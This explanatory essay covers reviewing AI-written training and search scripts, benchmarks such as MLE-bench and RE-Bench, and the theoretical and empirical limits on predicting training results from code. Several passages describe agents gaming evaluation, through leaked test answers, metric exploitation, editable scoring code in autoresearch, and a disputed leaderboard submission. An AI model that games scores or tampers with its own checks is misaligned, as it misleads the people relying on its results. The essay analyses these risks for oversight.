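# Reviewing AI-written code that runs a search or a training loop

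## Scripts that search and train, and the benchmarks that score them

A generated optimiser is an AI-written program that searches for the weights of a model, good settings for a training run, or a better version of a piece of code. Its author is usually an agent, a language model that writes code, runs it, reads the output and continues without a person at each step. The people responsible for the work often still want somebody to look at the code. The established way to do this is code review, in which someone other than the author reads a program and approves it, rejects it or asks for corrections before it goes into use. Pre-run review is code review by a person or another model before the program is allowed to run at all.

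Software teams developed code review on programs whose behaviour follows fairly directly from their text. For example, a careful reader of a function that adds sales tax to an invoice can work out the result for any invoice. A training script describes how to search for an answer, and the answer it finds also depends on the data, random numbers and the machine. How far a reviewer can predict that answer is an open and practical question.

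### Training, settings and held-back data

A machine-learning model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, its weights, and training is the process that finds values for them from examples. The standard method is gradient descent. For a small batch of examples the program computes which way each weight would have to move to reduce the error, moves every weight a little in that direction, and repeats:

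$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla L(w)$$

$L$ is the error on the batch, $\nabla L$ is its slope with respect to the weights, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, the size of the step. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that practitioners choose before training, whereas training finds the weights. Other hyperparameters include the number of layers in a network and the number of passes over the data. No formula gives the best values in advance, so practitioners try many combinations and compare the results.

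The comparison needs data that was not used in training, because a model can memorise its examples. Practitioners divide their data into three parts. They use the training set to fit the weights. The search uses the validation score, measured on the validation set, to choose between candidates. The test score is measured on the test set, which neither the search nor the agent has had access to, and it estimates how well the chosen model will do on new cases.

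A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. Training uses random numbers to set the starting weights and the order of the examples, among other things, so two runs of the same program with different seeds generally end with different models.

For example, a company might have 10,000 customer records, each marked with whether the customer later cancelled, and ask an agent for a classifier (a model that sorts cases into classes) to predict cancellations. The company keeps 1,000 records where the agent cannot reach them, as the hidden test. The agent writes a 60-line script, which a reviewer can read in ten minutes, that splits the remaining 9,000 records into 8,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. The script draws 200 settings at random, each a combination of learning rate, network size and penalty on large weights. It trains one small neural network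 per setting, measures each network's accuracy on the validation records, and saves the most accurate network.

### Three loops, one inside another

The cancellation script contains two loops, and the agent that wrote it supplies another around them. In outline:

```
for version in 1..50:                      # agent writes or edits the script
    for setting in 200 random settings:    # hyperparameter search
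        weights = random start
        for step in 1..1600:               # gradient descent
            weights = weights - rate * slope
        score = accuracy on 1,000 validation rows
    report the best score to the agent
```

Gradient descent is the innermost level. With batches of 100 rows, one pass over the 8,000 training rows takes 80 steps, and 20 passes take 1,600. The hyperparameter search repeats this training 200 times, so one run of the script makes 320,000 weight updates. Together, these two levels form the inner loop, the search inside one program.

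The outer loop is the agent's search over programs, in which it writes a script, runs it, scores it, and then keeps or discards it. An agent that tries 50 versions of the script trains 10,000 networks and keeps one. Each version uses the same 1,000 validation rows to choose among the 200 settings, and the agent uses those rows again to choose among the 50 versions. The 60 lines under review contain none of the outer loop, so a reviewer sees it only if somebody also provides the agent's history.

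The evaluator is the code that computes the score the loop optimizes. In the example it is a line or two that counts correct predictions, and both levels of selection depend on it.

### AIDE

AIDE, short for AI-Driven Exploration, is an outer loop that the company Weco AI released in 2024 and that Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, later specified formally. It stores every program the language model has written in a tree, where each branch leads from a program to an attempted improvement of it. A fixed rule, with no language model involved, decides what happens next:

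1. *Draft.* Until the tree holds a set number of independent starting points, AIDE asks the model for a brief plan and a single-file Python program that carries it out.
2. *Debug.* If a program has crashed, AIDE sends the model the error log and asks for a repair. After a limited number of repairs it gives up on that branch.
3. *Improve.* Otherwise AIDE usually takes the best working program and asks for exactly one change, such as a different optimiser, so that the effect of the change is measurable.
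4. *Submit.* When the budget runs out, AIDE returns the program with the best validation score.

At each step, AIDE gives the language model a summary instead of the full history. The summary includes the scores so far, debugging hints and, if a program runs a hyperparameter sweep, the settings involved. Programs like the cancellation script are therefore ordinary in AIDE, and one node of its tree can contain an entire search.

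Jiang and colleagues write the task as finding the program $s^*$ that maximises a score:

$$s^* = \arg\max_{s \in \mathcal{S}} h(s)$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the space of possible programs and $h$ is the evaluator. The AIDE paper calls $h$ stateless, meaning that AIDE can score each program independently of the others. In the cancellation example, $h$ also depends on the seed and on which 1,000 rows fell into the validation set, so a second run of the same script may return a different number. The notation is convenient, but it omits both dependencies and makes the score look like a property of the code alone.

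On 16 Kaggle competitions with tabular data, Jiang and colleagues found that AIDE with GPT-4 Turbo beat 51.4% of human participants on average. H2O, a conventional tool that searches a predefined range of models, beat 35.3%, though its search was limited to 600 seconds. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (NeurIPS 2025) later compared three search rules: greedy search, which always builds on the current best program; Monte Carlo tree search, which also spends attempts on less explored branches; and evolutionary search, which keeps a population of programs. On a set of easier tasks, the best pairing of search rule and editing steps raised the share of competitions with a medal from 39.6% to 47.7%.

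### Autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a much barer outer loop called autoresearch in March 2026. It trains a small language model on one graphics processor (GPU), and three files carry the design:

- `train.py` holds the model and the training loop. The agent may change anything in it, from the architecture to the batch size.
- `prepare.py` holds the data preparation and the evaluator. The agent must leave it alone.
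- `program.md` holds written instructions to the agent in ordinary English. The human edits this file.

Every training run lasts five minutes of wall-clock time, whatever the agent has changed, so the agent can run about twelve experiments an hour. The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of held-out text using the model's predictions. Lower is better. The score does not depend on the model's vocabulary, so the agent can use it to compare quite different architectures.

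The agent first runs the unmodified script to get a baseline. It then makes a change, records it in the version-control system git, runs the script and reads the score. Karpathy wrote in the announcement, reproduced in Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, that the agent accumulates commits (recorded changes) on a separate branch as it finds settings with a lower validation loss. It reverts changes that do not help. Autoresearch keeps one current best script and builds on it, unlike AIDE, which keeps a tree and can return to an old branch.

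A reviewer should notice that the agent is free to edit the code that applies the fixed time budget and scoring function. `prepare.py` defines both, but `train.py`, the editable file, contains the code that stops training when the budget is spent, calls the scoring function, and prints the result.

### MLE-bench

Most of the public evidence on how well such loops work comes from *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built at OpenAI from 75 past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given dataset. The team began with 5,673 completed competitions, discarded those that volunteers had set up, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. Of the final 75, they rated 15 as high in complexity, 38 as medium, and 22 as low, meaning that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours,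 not counting training time.

For each competition, the agent gets the description, the data, and 24 hours on a machine with a single GPU. Kaggle rarely publishes its test answers, so the team usually made a new test set, typically from 10% of the public training data. The agent can use a local server to check whether its submission file has a valid format, but the server returns no score.

A submission earns a medal if its test score would have earned one on the competition's private leaderboard, the final human ranking. The thresholds follow Kaggle's own:

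| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100–249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | top 100 teams | top 50 teams | top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of the field |
| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of the field |

*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) lists some of the resulting cut-offs. Gold goes to the top 16 of 3,330 teams in a contest to tell icebergs from ships in radar images, and to the top five of 50 teams in a contest to detect insults. MLE-bench's main score is the percentage of attempts that win a medal of any colour.

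Medals make competitions with different metrics comparable, but an agent that looks better by medals can look worse by percentiles. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a contest on recognising cacti in aerial photographs in which 150 human teams share a perfect score of 1.0. A submission that scores 0.99996 lands at about the 88th percentile and wins no medal. In the paper's experiments on 17 tasks, plain AIDE won gold twice as often as a modified version (11.8% of attempts against 5.9%), but the modified version submitted valid solutions more often and placed 10.4 percentile points higher on average.

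Chan and colleagues also built checks against cheating. The agent must produce its predictions with a model it has trained, so it may not write answers into the file from memory. It also may not look up solutions online. A tool based on GPT-4o checks the agent's logs for breaches of these rules. Another tool, Dolos, compares the submitted code with the 50 top public notebooks for the competition, and similarity above 60% disqualifies the attempt. In the 2024 experiments, neither check found a real violation.

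Contamination is harder to rule out. A language model may have been trained on discussions of the winning solutions, and plagiarism detectors don't catch borrowed strategies. The team measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition, using the average probability it assigned to the words of the competition page and the five most popular discussion posts. They found no correlation between familiarity and performance. They then rewrote all 75 descriptions to disguise their origin, and the medal rate went from 8.5% to 8.4%. This is decent evidence that contamination didn't inflate GPT-4o's scores, but the team didn't claim the same for later models, whose training data may include more of Kaggle's archives.

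### Medal rates from 2024 to 2026

The best agent of the original paper, AIDE with OpenAI's model o1-preview, won a medal in 16.9% of competitions. The outer loop mattered a great deal. With the same language model, GPT-4o, AIDE reached 8.7%, while two general-purpose agent frameworks reached 4.4% and 0.8%, partly because they tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes. Repetition helped as well. If $c$ of $n$ runs on a competition won a medal, the chance that $k$ runs drawn from those $n$ include at least one winner is

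$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and Chan and colleagues averaged this over the competitions. For o1-preview the figure rose from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. The program, the data and the model stayed the same in kind, so much of the difference between a medal and none came down to which attempt one happened to look at.

Those numbers are now out of date. In mid-February 2026 an agent called Disarray led the leaderboard in OpenAI's *MLE-bench* repository with 77.78%. OpenAI marked that entry for known leakage, which means its developers acknowledge that test answers reached the agent in some form. The best unmarked result was 61.33%, which MLEvolve reached in 12 hours and PiEvolve in 24. In May a developer wrote in *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* (warlockee, 2026) that a note of 24 April had paused submissions. The last two figures in the table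 below come from the developers' own papers.

| Agent | Time limit | Attempts or tasks with a medal | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE with o1-preview, 2024 | 24 hours | 16.9% | Chan and colleagues |
| MLEvolve with Gemini 3 Pro | 12 hours | 61.3% | OpenAI |
| Disarray (known leakage) | 24 hours | 77.8% | OpenAI |
| ScienceFlow | 24 hours | 70.2% | *ScienceFlow* |
| Pro$^2$ Agent | 48 hours | 76.0% | *Pro$^2$ Agent* |

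*ScienceFlow* (2026) reports an average over three full runs, with a standard error of 1.2 points. Counting a competition as won if any of the three runs won it raises the figure only slightly, to 72.0%. Extra attempts apparently help this agent much less than they helped o1-preview. Extra hours still help. ScienceFlow had a documented medal in 35 of the 75 competitions by the fourth hour and in 54 by the end. *Pro$^2$ Agent* (2026) reports 57 medals in 75 competitions, but with twice the standard time.

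Gaps of a few points between leading agents deserve little weight because the agents ran on different hardware and for different lengths of time, and the benchmark has known faults. OpenAI lists four competitions whose public files leak information about the test answers. In one, where agents predict which requests for free pizza succeed, a field containing the giver's username reveals the outcome. Medals in four competitions add 5.3 percentage points to an agent's medal rate. OpenAI has postponed the fixes to a second version so that existing results stay comparable.

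The overall rise from 17% to 70% is much too large for these faults to explain. AI developers also treat the benchmark as a measure of something important. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card, the safety document released with the model in April 2026, lists MLE-Bench among its tests of AI self-improvement.

### RE-Bench

RE-Bench, which the research organisation METR published in November 2024, is smaller and closer to the work of an AI laboratory. It has seven open-ended research-engineering tasks, such as making a GPU program run faster or fitting a law that predicts how a model improves with size. Each task comes with a starting solution and a scoring function, and METR scales the results so that the starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. For comparison, 61 human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. The best agents of 2024 scored about four times as high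 as the experts when given two hours, but the experts were narrowly ahead at eight hours. METR also ran the AIDE loop, and Jiang and colleagues report that its final solution to the GPU task beat the human experts even when they had longer to work. Agents on RE-Bench can often run the scoring function as they work, so the benchmark has also become a place to observe metric exploitation, which means raising the score without achieving what it was meant to measure.

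### What the scores leave out

An MLE-bench grader compares a file of predictions with the answers. The code that produced the file doesn't affect the score, so a readable 60-line script earns the same medal as thousands of lines of tangled code if the predictions are equally good. The log reader and the plagiarism detector check what the agent did after the run, but only for cheating.

Some newer benchmarks record more of the search. Bespoke Labs plots, hour by hour, the best validation score so far and the same submission's test score, which the agent never sees. A drop in the test score shows that the agent has begun to overfit the validation set. To test whether a reviewer could have predicted such results, an experimenter would have to show the reviewer the cancellation script before it runs, record the accuracy and failures the reviewer expects, and compare them with the outcome. Medal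 rates don't measure how well reviewers predict results, so their rise since 2024 is no evidence that generated optimisers have become easier or harder to review.

Reading an agent's code after a run may not settle what the agent saw, as a dispute over one leaderboard submission suggests. In *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results* (BenMyoung), a team from the company Dalpha submitted what would have been the top result and later published samples of its agent's code. One commenter noticed that Dalpha's tool for checking submissions ran the full grading command, which prints the test score and the medal thresholds, while the official tool returns only whether the file is valid. The published wrapper appeared to discard the score, but it relied on a function Dalpha had not published, so the commenter could not tell from the code what the agent had seen. BenMyoung answered that the agent only ever received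 "valid" or "invalid". The commenter had also asked for logs of the tool calls, which would have shown what each one returned, but Dalpha gave only rough counts of how often the agent had used the tool.

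## What the code settles and what only a run decides

A reviewer who reads a script before it runs has a harder task than the commenter in the Dalpha dispute, because there are no results yet. But some facts about the run follow from the code alone, and a formula helps separate them from the rest.

### The search as a formula

The cancellation script keeps the setting whose trained model scores highest on the validation data:

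$$\hat\lambda = \arg\max_{\lambda \in \{\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n\}} V\big(T(D_{\text{train}}, \lambda, r, e),\ D_{\text{val}}\big)$$

The script draws the candidate settings $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ at random from a permitted range $\Lambda$. The training procedure $T$ takes the training data, one setting, a random seed $r$ and a computing environment $e$, and returns a model. The evaluator $V$ scores that model on the validation data.

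| Symbol | In the cancellation script | What the text gives a reader |
|---|---|---|
| $T$, training procedure | Gradient descent, batches of 100 rows, 20 passes | Every step, up to the calls into libraries |
| $\Lambda$, range of settings | Limits on learning rate, network size and penalty | All of it |
| $n$, budget of trials | 200 | All of it |
| $V$, evaluator | Share of correct predictions | All of it |
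| $D$, data | 9,000 customer records | A file name and some column names |
| $r$, seed | Starting weights, order of the rows, the 200 draws | At most a number |
| $e$, environment | Processor and library versions | Usually nothing |

The AIDE formula made the score a function of the program alone. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds the dataset as a second input, and its language models picked the better of two programs somewhat more often when they also had a written report on the data. The model in *MLE-World* predicts a script's output from the code, the installed package versions, the time limit and an overview of the data files.

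A reader who knows a symbol's value may still not know its effect. If the script contains the line `seed = 7`, nobody can work out by eye which 200 settings that seed will produce, but running only the lines that draw the settings would print the list almost at once. By contrast, even a reviewer with the customer file open beside the code would have to train the networks to learn which one wins. Library versions matter even if the reviewer knows every library well, because an update that changes a default value changes what the program does without any edit to its 60 lines.

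### Visible, provable, or known only by running

A reviewer can find some properties of the cancellation script by reading the code, such as which file it opens, how many networks it trains, which score it ranks them by and where it saves the top-ranked one. This can still take care, because a script may assemble a file name from pieces or import a library that opens other files.

To prove other properties, the reviewer has to reason about every possible run but doesn't need the data. For example, the saved network's learning rate lies in the stated range because the script never alters a setting after drawing it. Its validation accuracy is at least as high as that of the other 199 networks because the script keeps the maximum. The run ends because each loop repeats a fixed number of times and each repetition does a limited amount of work.

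Only a run shows which of the 200 settings performs best, how accurate the resulting network is, and whether any networks diverged, meaning that their weights grew without limit. A run is also needed to find out what the best network has learned, for example whether it predicts cancellations from recent complaints or mostly from the customer's postcode.

A small edit can change what a reviewer is able to prove. Suppose the agent replaces the 20 passes with one of these stopping rules:

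- *Stop when a pass fails to lower the validation error rate by at least 0.001.* The error rate lies between 0 and 1, so it can fall by 0.001 at most 1,000 times. Training therefore ends after about 1,000 passes at the latest, whatever the data.
- *Stop when validation accuracy reaches 95%.* The network may never get there. Whether training ends now depends on the customer records, and the reviewer cannot prove it from the text.

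The two rules look equally harmless on the page.

### Rice's theorem and its limits

The best-known general result about reading programs is Rice's theorem. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, summarised it as "no nontrivial class is completely recursive". Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the usual modern form. Number all programs, and let $\varphi_x$ be the partial function that program $x$ computes, which has an output for each input on which the program halts and no output elsewhere. Let $P$ be a set of such functions, for instance all those that return predictions for every customer file. $P$ is non-trivial if at least one computable function belongs to it and at least one does not. The theorem states that for every non-trivial $P$ the set

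$$I_P = \{x : \varphi_x \in P\}$$

is undecidable. In other words, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always answer correctly, in finite time, whether the function it computes belongs to $P$.

The proof relies on the halting problem. Suppose a checker could decide whether a program returns predictions for every customer file. Any program $Q$ can be placed in front of a script that is sure to return them. The combined program runs $Q$ on some fixed input, ignores the result, and then trains and predicts as before, so it returns predictions exactly when $Q$ halts. The checker could therefore decide whether $Q$ halts, for any $Q$, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

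This result has limited bearing on code review. It rules out any single method that works for all programs, but it doesn't determine how hard a particular program is to analyse. The cancellation script, for example, is easy to prove things about because its loops are fixed.

The theorem also concerns only the function that a program computes. As Gumbau Mezquita notes, a property of the program's description, such as having at most 100 states, is decidable. Arbital's *Rice's Theorem* gives the example of halting within five steps, which describes how a machine works and which anyone can check by running it for five steps. Making at most 320,000 weight updates is the same sort of property.

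Rice's theorem concerns checkers that must give a correct yes or no for every program, whereas a reviewer can reject any program that is hard to analyse. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) shows that a checker that never certifies wrongly must reject some good programs. The paper constructs a program that first runs the checker on the program's own text. If the checker certifies that the program has the desired property, the program then violates it, and otherwise the program behaves well. An accurate checker must therefore refuse to certify this program, even though the program then has the property.

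Rejecting a script in code review usually does little harm, because the agent can rewrite it in a plainer form, with a loop of fixed length in place of an open-ended one. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) recommends something similar for AI systems in general. It applies Rice's theorem to arbitrary AI models and concludes that designers should build in the guarantees they want, starting with a guarantee that the model halts after finitely many steps.

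Finally, a run with a fixed budget on a finite machine is decidable. A reviewer can find out whether setting 137 wins by training all 200 networks and comparing the results. Gumbau Mezquita's objection to the proposal by Melo and colleagues is that halting makes only a single fixed system decidable, and guarantees nothing about what that system becomes after modifying itself. He adds that checking even the single system can, in the worst case, take an impractical amount of computing. The first objection has little force for a reviewer with one script, one dataset and one machine. The second describes the reviewer's position quite well, because the full run is sure to give the answer, but for most training runs nobody knows a shorter method.

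### A threshold that comes from the data

Some training runs do have a shortcut. Take gradient descent on the simplest possible error curve, $f(x) = a x^2/2$, where $x$ is the distance of a single weight from its best value and $a$ is the curvature. The slope at $x$ is $ax$, so each step multiplies $x$ by a constant:

$$x \leftarrow x - \eta a x = (1 - \eta a)\,x, \qquad x_t = (1 - \eta a)^t\, x_0$$

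The distance to the best value shrinks with each step if $1 - \eta a$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, which for a positive learning rate means $\eta < 2/a$. Above that threshold, each step overshoots the best value by more than the last one did.

| Learning rate $\eta$ | Curvature $a$ | Factor per step | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 10 | −0.90 | about 0.00003 of the start |
| 0.21 | 10 | −1.10 | about 14,000 times the start |
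| 0.19 | 11 | −1.09 | about 5,500 times the start |

A reviewer could see the learning rate change between the first two rows. The third row uses the same code as the first, but its curvature, which comes from the data, differs by 10%, and that is enough to turn a successful run into a useless one.

The curvature $a$ depends on the data. Suppose the model predicts a number $y$ from one column $z$ as $w z$, with half the mean squared error as its loss. Then $a$ is the mean of $z^2$. If $z$ is the time a customer spends on the phone, in hours, and $a$ is 10, any learning rate below 0.2 works. If the same column is in minutes, each value is 60 times larger, so $a$ is 36,000 and the threshold drops to about 0.00006.

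Many scripts remove this dependence by standardising their columns, shifting and scaling each one so that its mean is 0 and its mean square is 1. The curvature in the one-column example is then 1 for any data, and the threshold is 2. With $k$ standardised columns the largest curvature in any direction is at most $k$, so a linear model with 20 columns converges at every learning rate below 0.1, provided each step uses all the training rows. A reviewer can therefore establish convergence by reading the code. The two lines that do the standardising deserve close attention because this conclusion depends on them.

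Neural networks don't have a single curvature, since the curvature changes as the weights move. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, found the exact threshold for a problem that shares some of this difficulty. The program has to find two vectors $u$ and $v$ whose inner product equals a target number $y$, and it minimises $\frac{1}{2}(u^\top v - y)^2$. Writing $N$ for $\|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2$ at the starting point, they proved that for almost every start the largest workable learning rate is

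$$\eta^* = \min\left\{ \frac{1}{|y|},\ \frac{8}{N + \sqrt{N^2 - 16\,y\,(u^\top v - y)}} \right\}$$

The target comes from the data, and in practice the starting point comes from the seed. When $u$ and $v$ are single numbers and the target is 1, the step-size threshold is 0.67 for a start at $u = v = 2$ and 0.25 for a start at $u = v = 3$. So even in a case that mathematicians have solved completely, a reader cannot tell from the code alone whether training will converge.

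The outcome is predictable well below the threshold, but close to it, arbitrarily small changes in the starting point lead to very different solutions. Liang and Montúfar also showed that adding a penalty on large weights, as the cancellation script does, makes it unpredictable near the threshold whether gradient descent converges at all. With a small enough learning rate, gradient descent on the penalised problem ends at the best solution nearest its start. The proofs cover only this kind of factorisation, and Liang and Montúfar say that extending them to general neural networks needs further work. The same two regimes did appear, though, in an experiment with a three-layer network trained on two classes of small photographs. The size of the final weights varied smoothly with the learning rate at moderate rates and changed erratically from one rate to the next at large ones.

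### The fractal boundary

For the quadratic, the boundary between learning rates that work and those that don't is a single point. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, mapped the same boundary for a small neural network and found an extremely jagged fractal, a shape that keeps showing new detail however far one magnifies it. The Mandelbrot set, the standard example of a fractal, comes from a similar procedure of repeating one formula many times and recording which values of a constant keep the result bounded.

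Sohl-Dickstein's network had 16 inputs, one hidden layer of 16 units and 272 weights. He trained it on 272 random data points with random labels, usually for 500 steps, with separate learning rates for the two layers. He kept the data and starting weights fixed and varied only the learning rates over a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 values, so one picture took nearly 17 million training runs. He coloured each point blue if training converged and red if it diverged. Then he magnified part of the boundary by a factor of two and repeated the process, about 50 times in a sequence.

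New detail kept appearing over more than ten orders of magnitude, until the computer's number format ran out of digits. He repeated the experiment with two other functions inside the network, with small batches, with a single data point, and with a grid over a different pair of hyperparameters, and got a fractal each time. The small-batch result surprised him because he had expected the randomness of the batches to blur the fine structure.

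Sohl-Dickstein saw fractal structure only at the boundary, so the finding does not imply that training is unpredictable at ordinary settings. He chose by hand which regions to magnify, and says this biases the pictures. He also points out that some stretches of the boundary can't be fractal. When the first layer's learning rate is close to zero, only the second layer trains, and the problem reduces to linear regression, whose behaviour follows a known formula.

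The direct effect on the cancellation script is probably small. If some of its 200 settings lie near the boundary, a reader can't tell which will diverge, but diverged networks usually predict badly and lose the comparison. The indirect effect may matter more. Sohl-Dickstein notes that the best hyperparameters typically lie near the edge of instability, so a search for the best score moves towards the region where small changes have the largest effects.

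Later work has extended the result in both directions, to simpler functions and to larger networks. Liu (2024), in *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity*, ran gradient descent on a quadratic with a small ripple added:

$$f(x) = x^2 + \epsilon \cos(2\pi x/\lambda)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the ripple and $\epsilon$ is its height. Without the ripple, the boundary is the single learning rate $\eta = 1$. Liu found that the boundary stays simple as long as $\epsilon/\lambda^2$ is below about $1/(2\pi^2)$, or 0.05, and becomes fractal above that. The curve also stops being convex at this value, so it no longer bends upwards everywhere. Neural networks usually have non-convex error curves, so Liu's result suggests why fractal boundaries might be common, though he tested only artificial functions.

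In *Mapping the Edge of Chaos*, Torkamandi (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next character of Shakespeare's works. Torkamandi trained its 95,973 weights with Adam, a popular refinement of gradient descent, varying one learning rate for the attention layers and another for everything else. The results showed a stable region surrounded by a chaotic border. The border's estimated fractal dimension was between 1.54 and 1.98 (a smooth curve has dimension 1 and a filled area has dimension 2). These estimates need some caution because Torkamandi counted a run as converged only if its final loss was low, steady and clearly below its early loss, so some of the failures in the picture may have been slow or noisy without diverging.

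*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) repeated the original experiment with eight data points, and the boundary was still jagged at 25-fold magnification. All of these networks are tiny by current standards, and it is still unknown whether the boundary looks the same for a model with billions of weights.

### Variation between seeds and between machines

Even if a script avoids the boundary and all its networks train without trouble, its results can vary from seed to seed. Fixing the seed does not remove all the variation, because computers round numbers, and the order of addition can therefore change a sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can change from run to run, so two runs of the same script with the same seed may differ slightly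 after the first step.

Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility in deep learning*, trained about 500,000 networks to measure how much such small differences matter. Their main example is a 12-layer image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits, with half the training labels corrupted. They trained pairs of networks whose starting weights differed by a tiny amount, and the two trained networks gave different answers to the same input about 2.9% of the time. Making the initial difference smaller did not reduce the disagreement.

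In the most extreme test, the starting weights of two networks differed by the smallest amount the computer can represent. 47.7% of such pairs ended in different regions of the space of possible weights. Changes of every size, from a new seed down to rounding errors, produced a similar spread in how well the networks did on new data.

Hardware made little difference to this sensitivity. Ly and Gong ran the test on a GPU, whose results vary slightly between runs, and on a CPU set up to repeat calculations exactly. On both, the size of the initial change mattered just as little, which rules out accumulated rounding noise as the only cause. Fixing the seed and using a CPU therefore makes a run repeatable but no easier to predict, though the comparison doesn't show how much a script's accuracy would change if a company moved it from one processor to the other.

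Ly and Gong propose an explanation that involves a stronger form of unpredictability than Sohl-Dickstein's boundary. Near an ordinary fractal boundary, you can eventually determine which side a starting point is on by specifying it more precisely. In a riddled basin, extra precision hardly helps, because every starting point that leads to one outcome has others arbitrarily close to it that lead elsewhere. Ly and Gong showed that a network with four weights meets the theoretical conditions for this. For large networks, their measurements fit the explanation, but they have no proof. The corrupted labels also make their main example unusually hard to learn, although they report the same pattern with uncorrupted labels.

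How much a 2.9% disagreement matters depends on what the reviewer wants to predict. If the cancellation networks behaved similarly, two runs would disagree about 29 of the 1,000 validation customers. Their accuracies could then differ by at most 2.9 percentage points, and probably by much less, since each network would be right about some of those customers. A reviewer who has seen one run could therefore predict the accuracy of the next fairly well. That forecast would be much less useful for predicting which of two nearly equal settings will win, or how the saved model will treat a particular customer.

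Lower learning rates make training more reproducible, but in most of the configurations that Ly and Gong tested, they also made the trained networks worse. The best results often came from the sensitive region. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that networks reached 90% validation accuracy in the fewest passes at learning rates where almost every starting point was sensitive to small changes. The cancellation script ranks its 200 settings by validation accuracy alone, so it will tend to pick a setting whose result is hard to predict.

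## How well results can be predicted from the code

A rough forecast may be good enough to act on even when the exact result can't be predicted. For example, it would help a reviewer to know which of two scripts will probably score higher, or whether a script is likely to crash after six hours. Several research groups have measured how often such forecasts are correct. In these studies, a language model usually reads the code and makes the forecast, because the groups wanted their agents to avoid running every program.

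### Choosing the better of two programs

Zheng and colleagues showed language models two programs for the same Kaggle task and asked which would get the better test score. The programs were written by AIDE and AutoMind, an agent that adds a library of expert advice to AIDE's tree search, during runs on 26 MLE-bench tasks. The team removed duplicates and programs that crashed, limited how many programs could use the same method, and kept 895. After discarding ambiguous pairs, they had 18,438 comparisons.

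A language model can't read a dataset of several gigabytes, so the team also prepared a written report on each one. GPT-5.1 wrote a script to summarise the data, a person checked that the script had run without errors, and GPT-5.1 turned the printed figures into advice. In one example, 8.5% of the cases were positive, and GPT-5.1 wrote that the classes were badly unbalanced and that accuracy would be a poor measure.

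| Basis for the choice | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50.0% |
| Rule: the more complex program wins | 50.8% |
| Code and task description | 56.7% |
| The same, plus unrelated context | 56.8% |
| The same, plus printed statistics on the data | 59.0% |
| The same, plus the written report | 61.3% |
| Running both programs and comparing validation scores | 72.2% |

The four rows from code alone to the written report come from a separate analysis of what information the model needs. In the main experiment, the models always had the report. DeepSeek-V3.2 in reasoning mode chose correctly in 61.5% of cases, and GPT-5.1 did so in 58.8%.

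Reading the code alone therefore closes about 30% of the gap in accuracy between guessing at random and running both programs, and adding the report raises this to about half. Unrelated context made no difference, so the gain apparently comes from the report's content. A few raw rows of data hardly helped. This suggests that a reviewer of the cancellation script should ask for a one-page summary of the customer records along with the 60 lines of code.

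Accuracy varied widely between tasks. DeepSeek chose correctly in 76.4% of pairs on a task about matching phrases from patents, but in only 38.7% on a task about predicting forest types from map data. On seven of the 26 tasks it did worse than a coin toss. A reviewer with a new dataset has no obvious way to know how accurate such predictions will be on it. Each program also appears in many pairs, so the 18,438 comparisons provide much less evidence than the same number of independent comparisons would.

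Zheng and colleagues also checked whether the models were only distinguishing rough early drafts from polished late ones. If so, pairs from a single agent run should have been easier than pairs from different runs, but DeepSeek's accuracy was slightly lower on the single-run pairs, at 60.4% compared with 61.7%.

Across five Qwen models, ranging from 4 billion parameters to about a trillion, accuracy levelled off after 30 billion. Reasoning before answering helped more than size, raising DeepSeek's accuracy from 55.9% to 61.3%. All of these models are from 2025, and newer ones that reason better may well be more accurate.

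### Picking the best of five

An agent usually has more than two candidate programs to choose from. When Zheng and colleagues asked DeepSeek to rank several programs at once, it put the best one first in 43.4% of groups of three and 31.1% of groups of five. They conclude that the model cannot tell programs apart when it compares more than two at once.

DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 61.3% with two programs to 31.1% with five, but it stayed about 11 percentage points above chance, which fell from 50% to 20%. The correlation between its ranking and the true ranking also stayed between 0.22 and 0.25 for every group size, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect match. Its ability to rank programs therefore seems about equally weak at every group size, and with five programs it still picks the wrong one as best more than two-thirds of the time.

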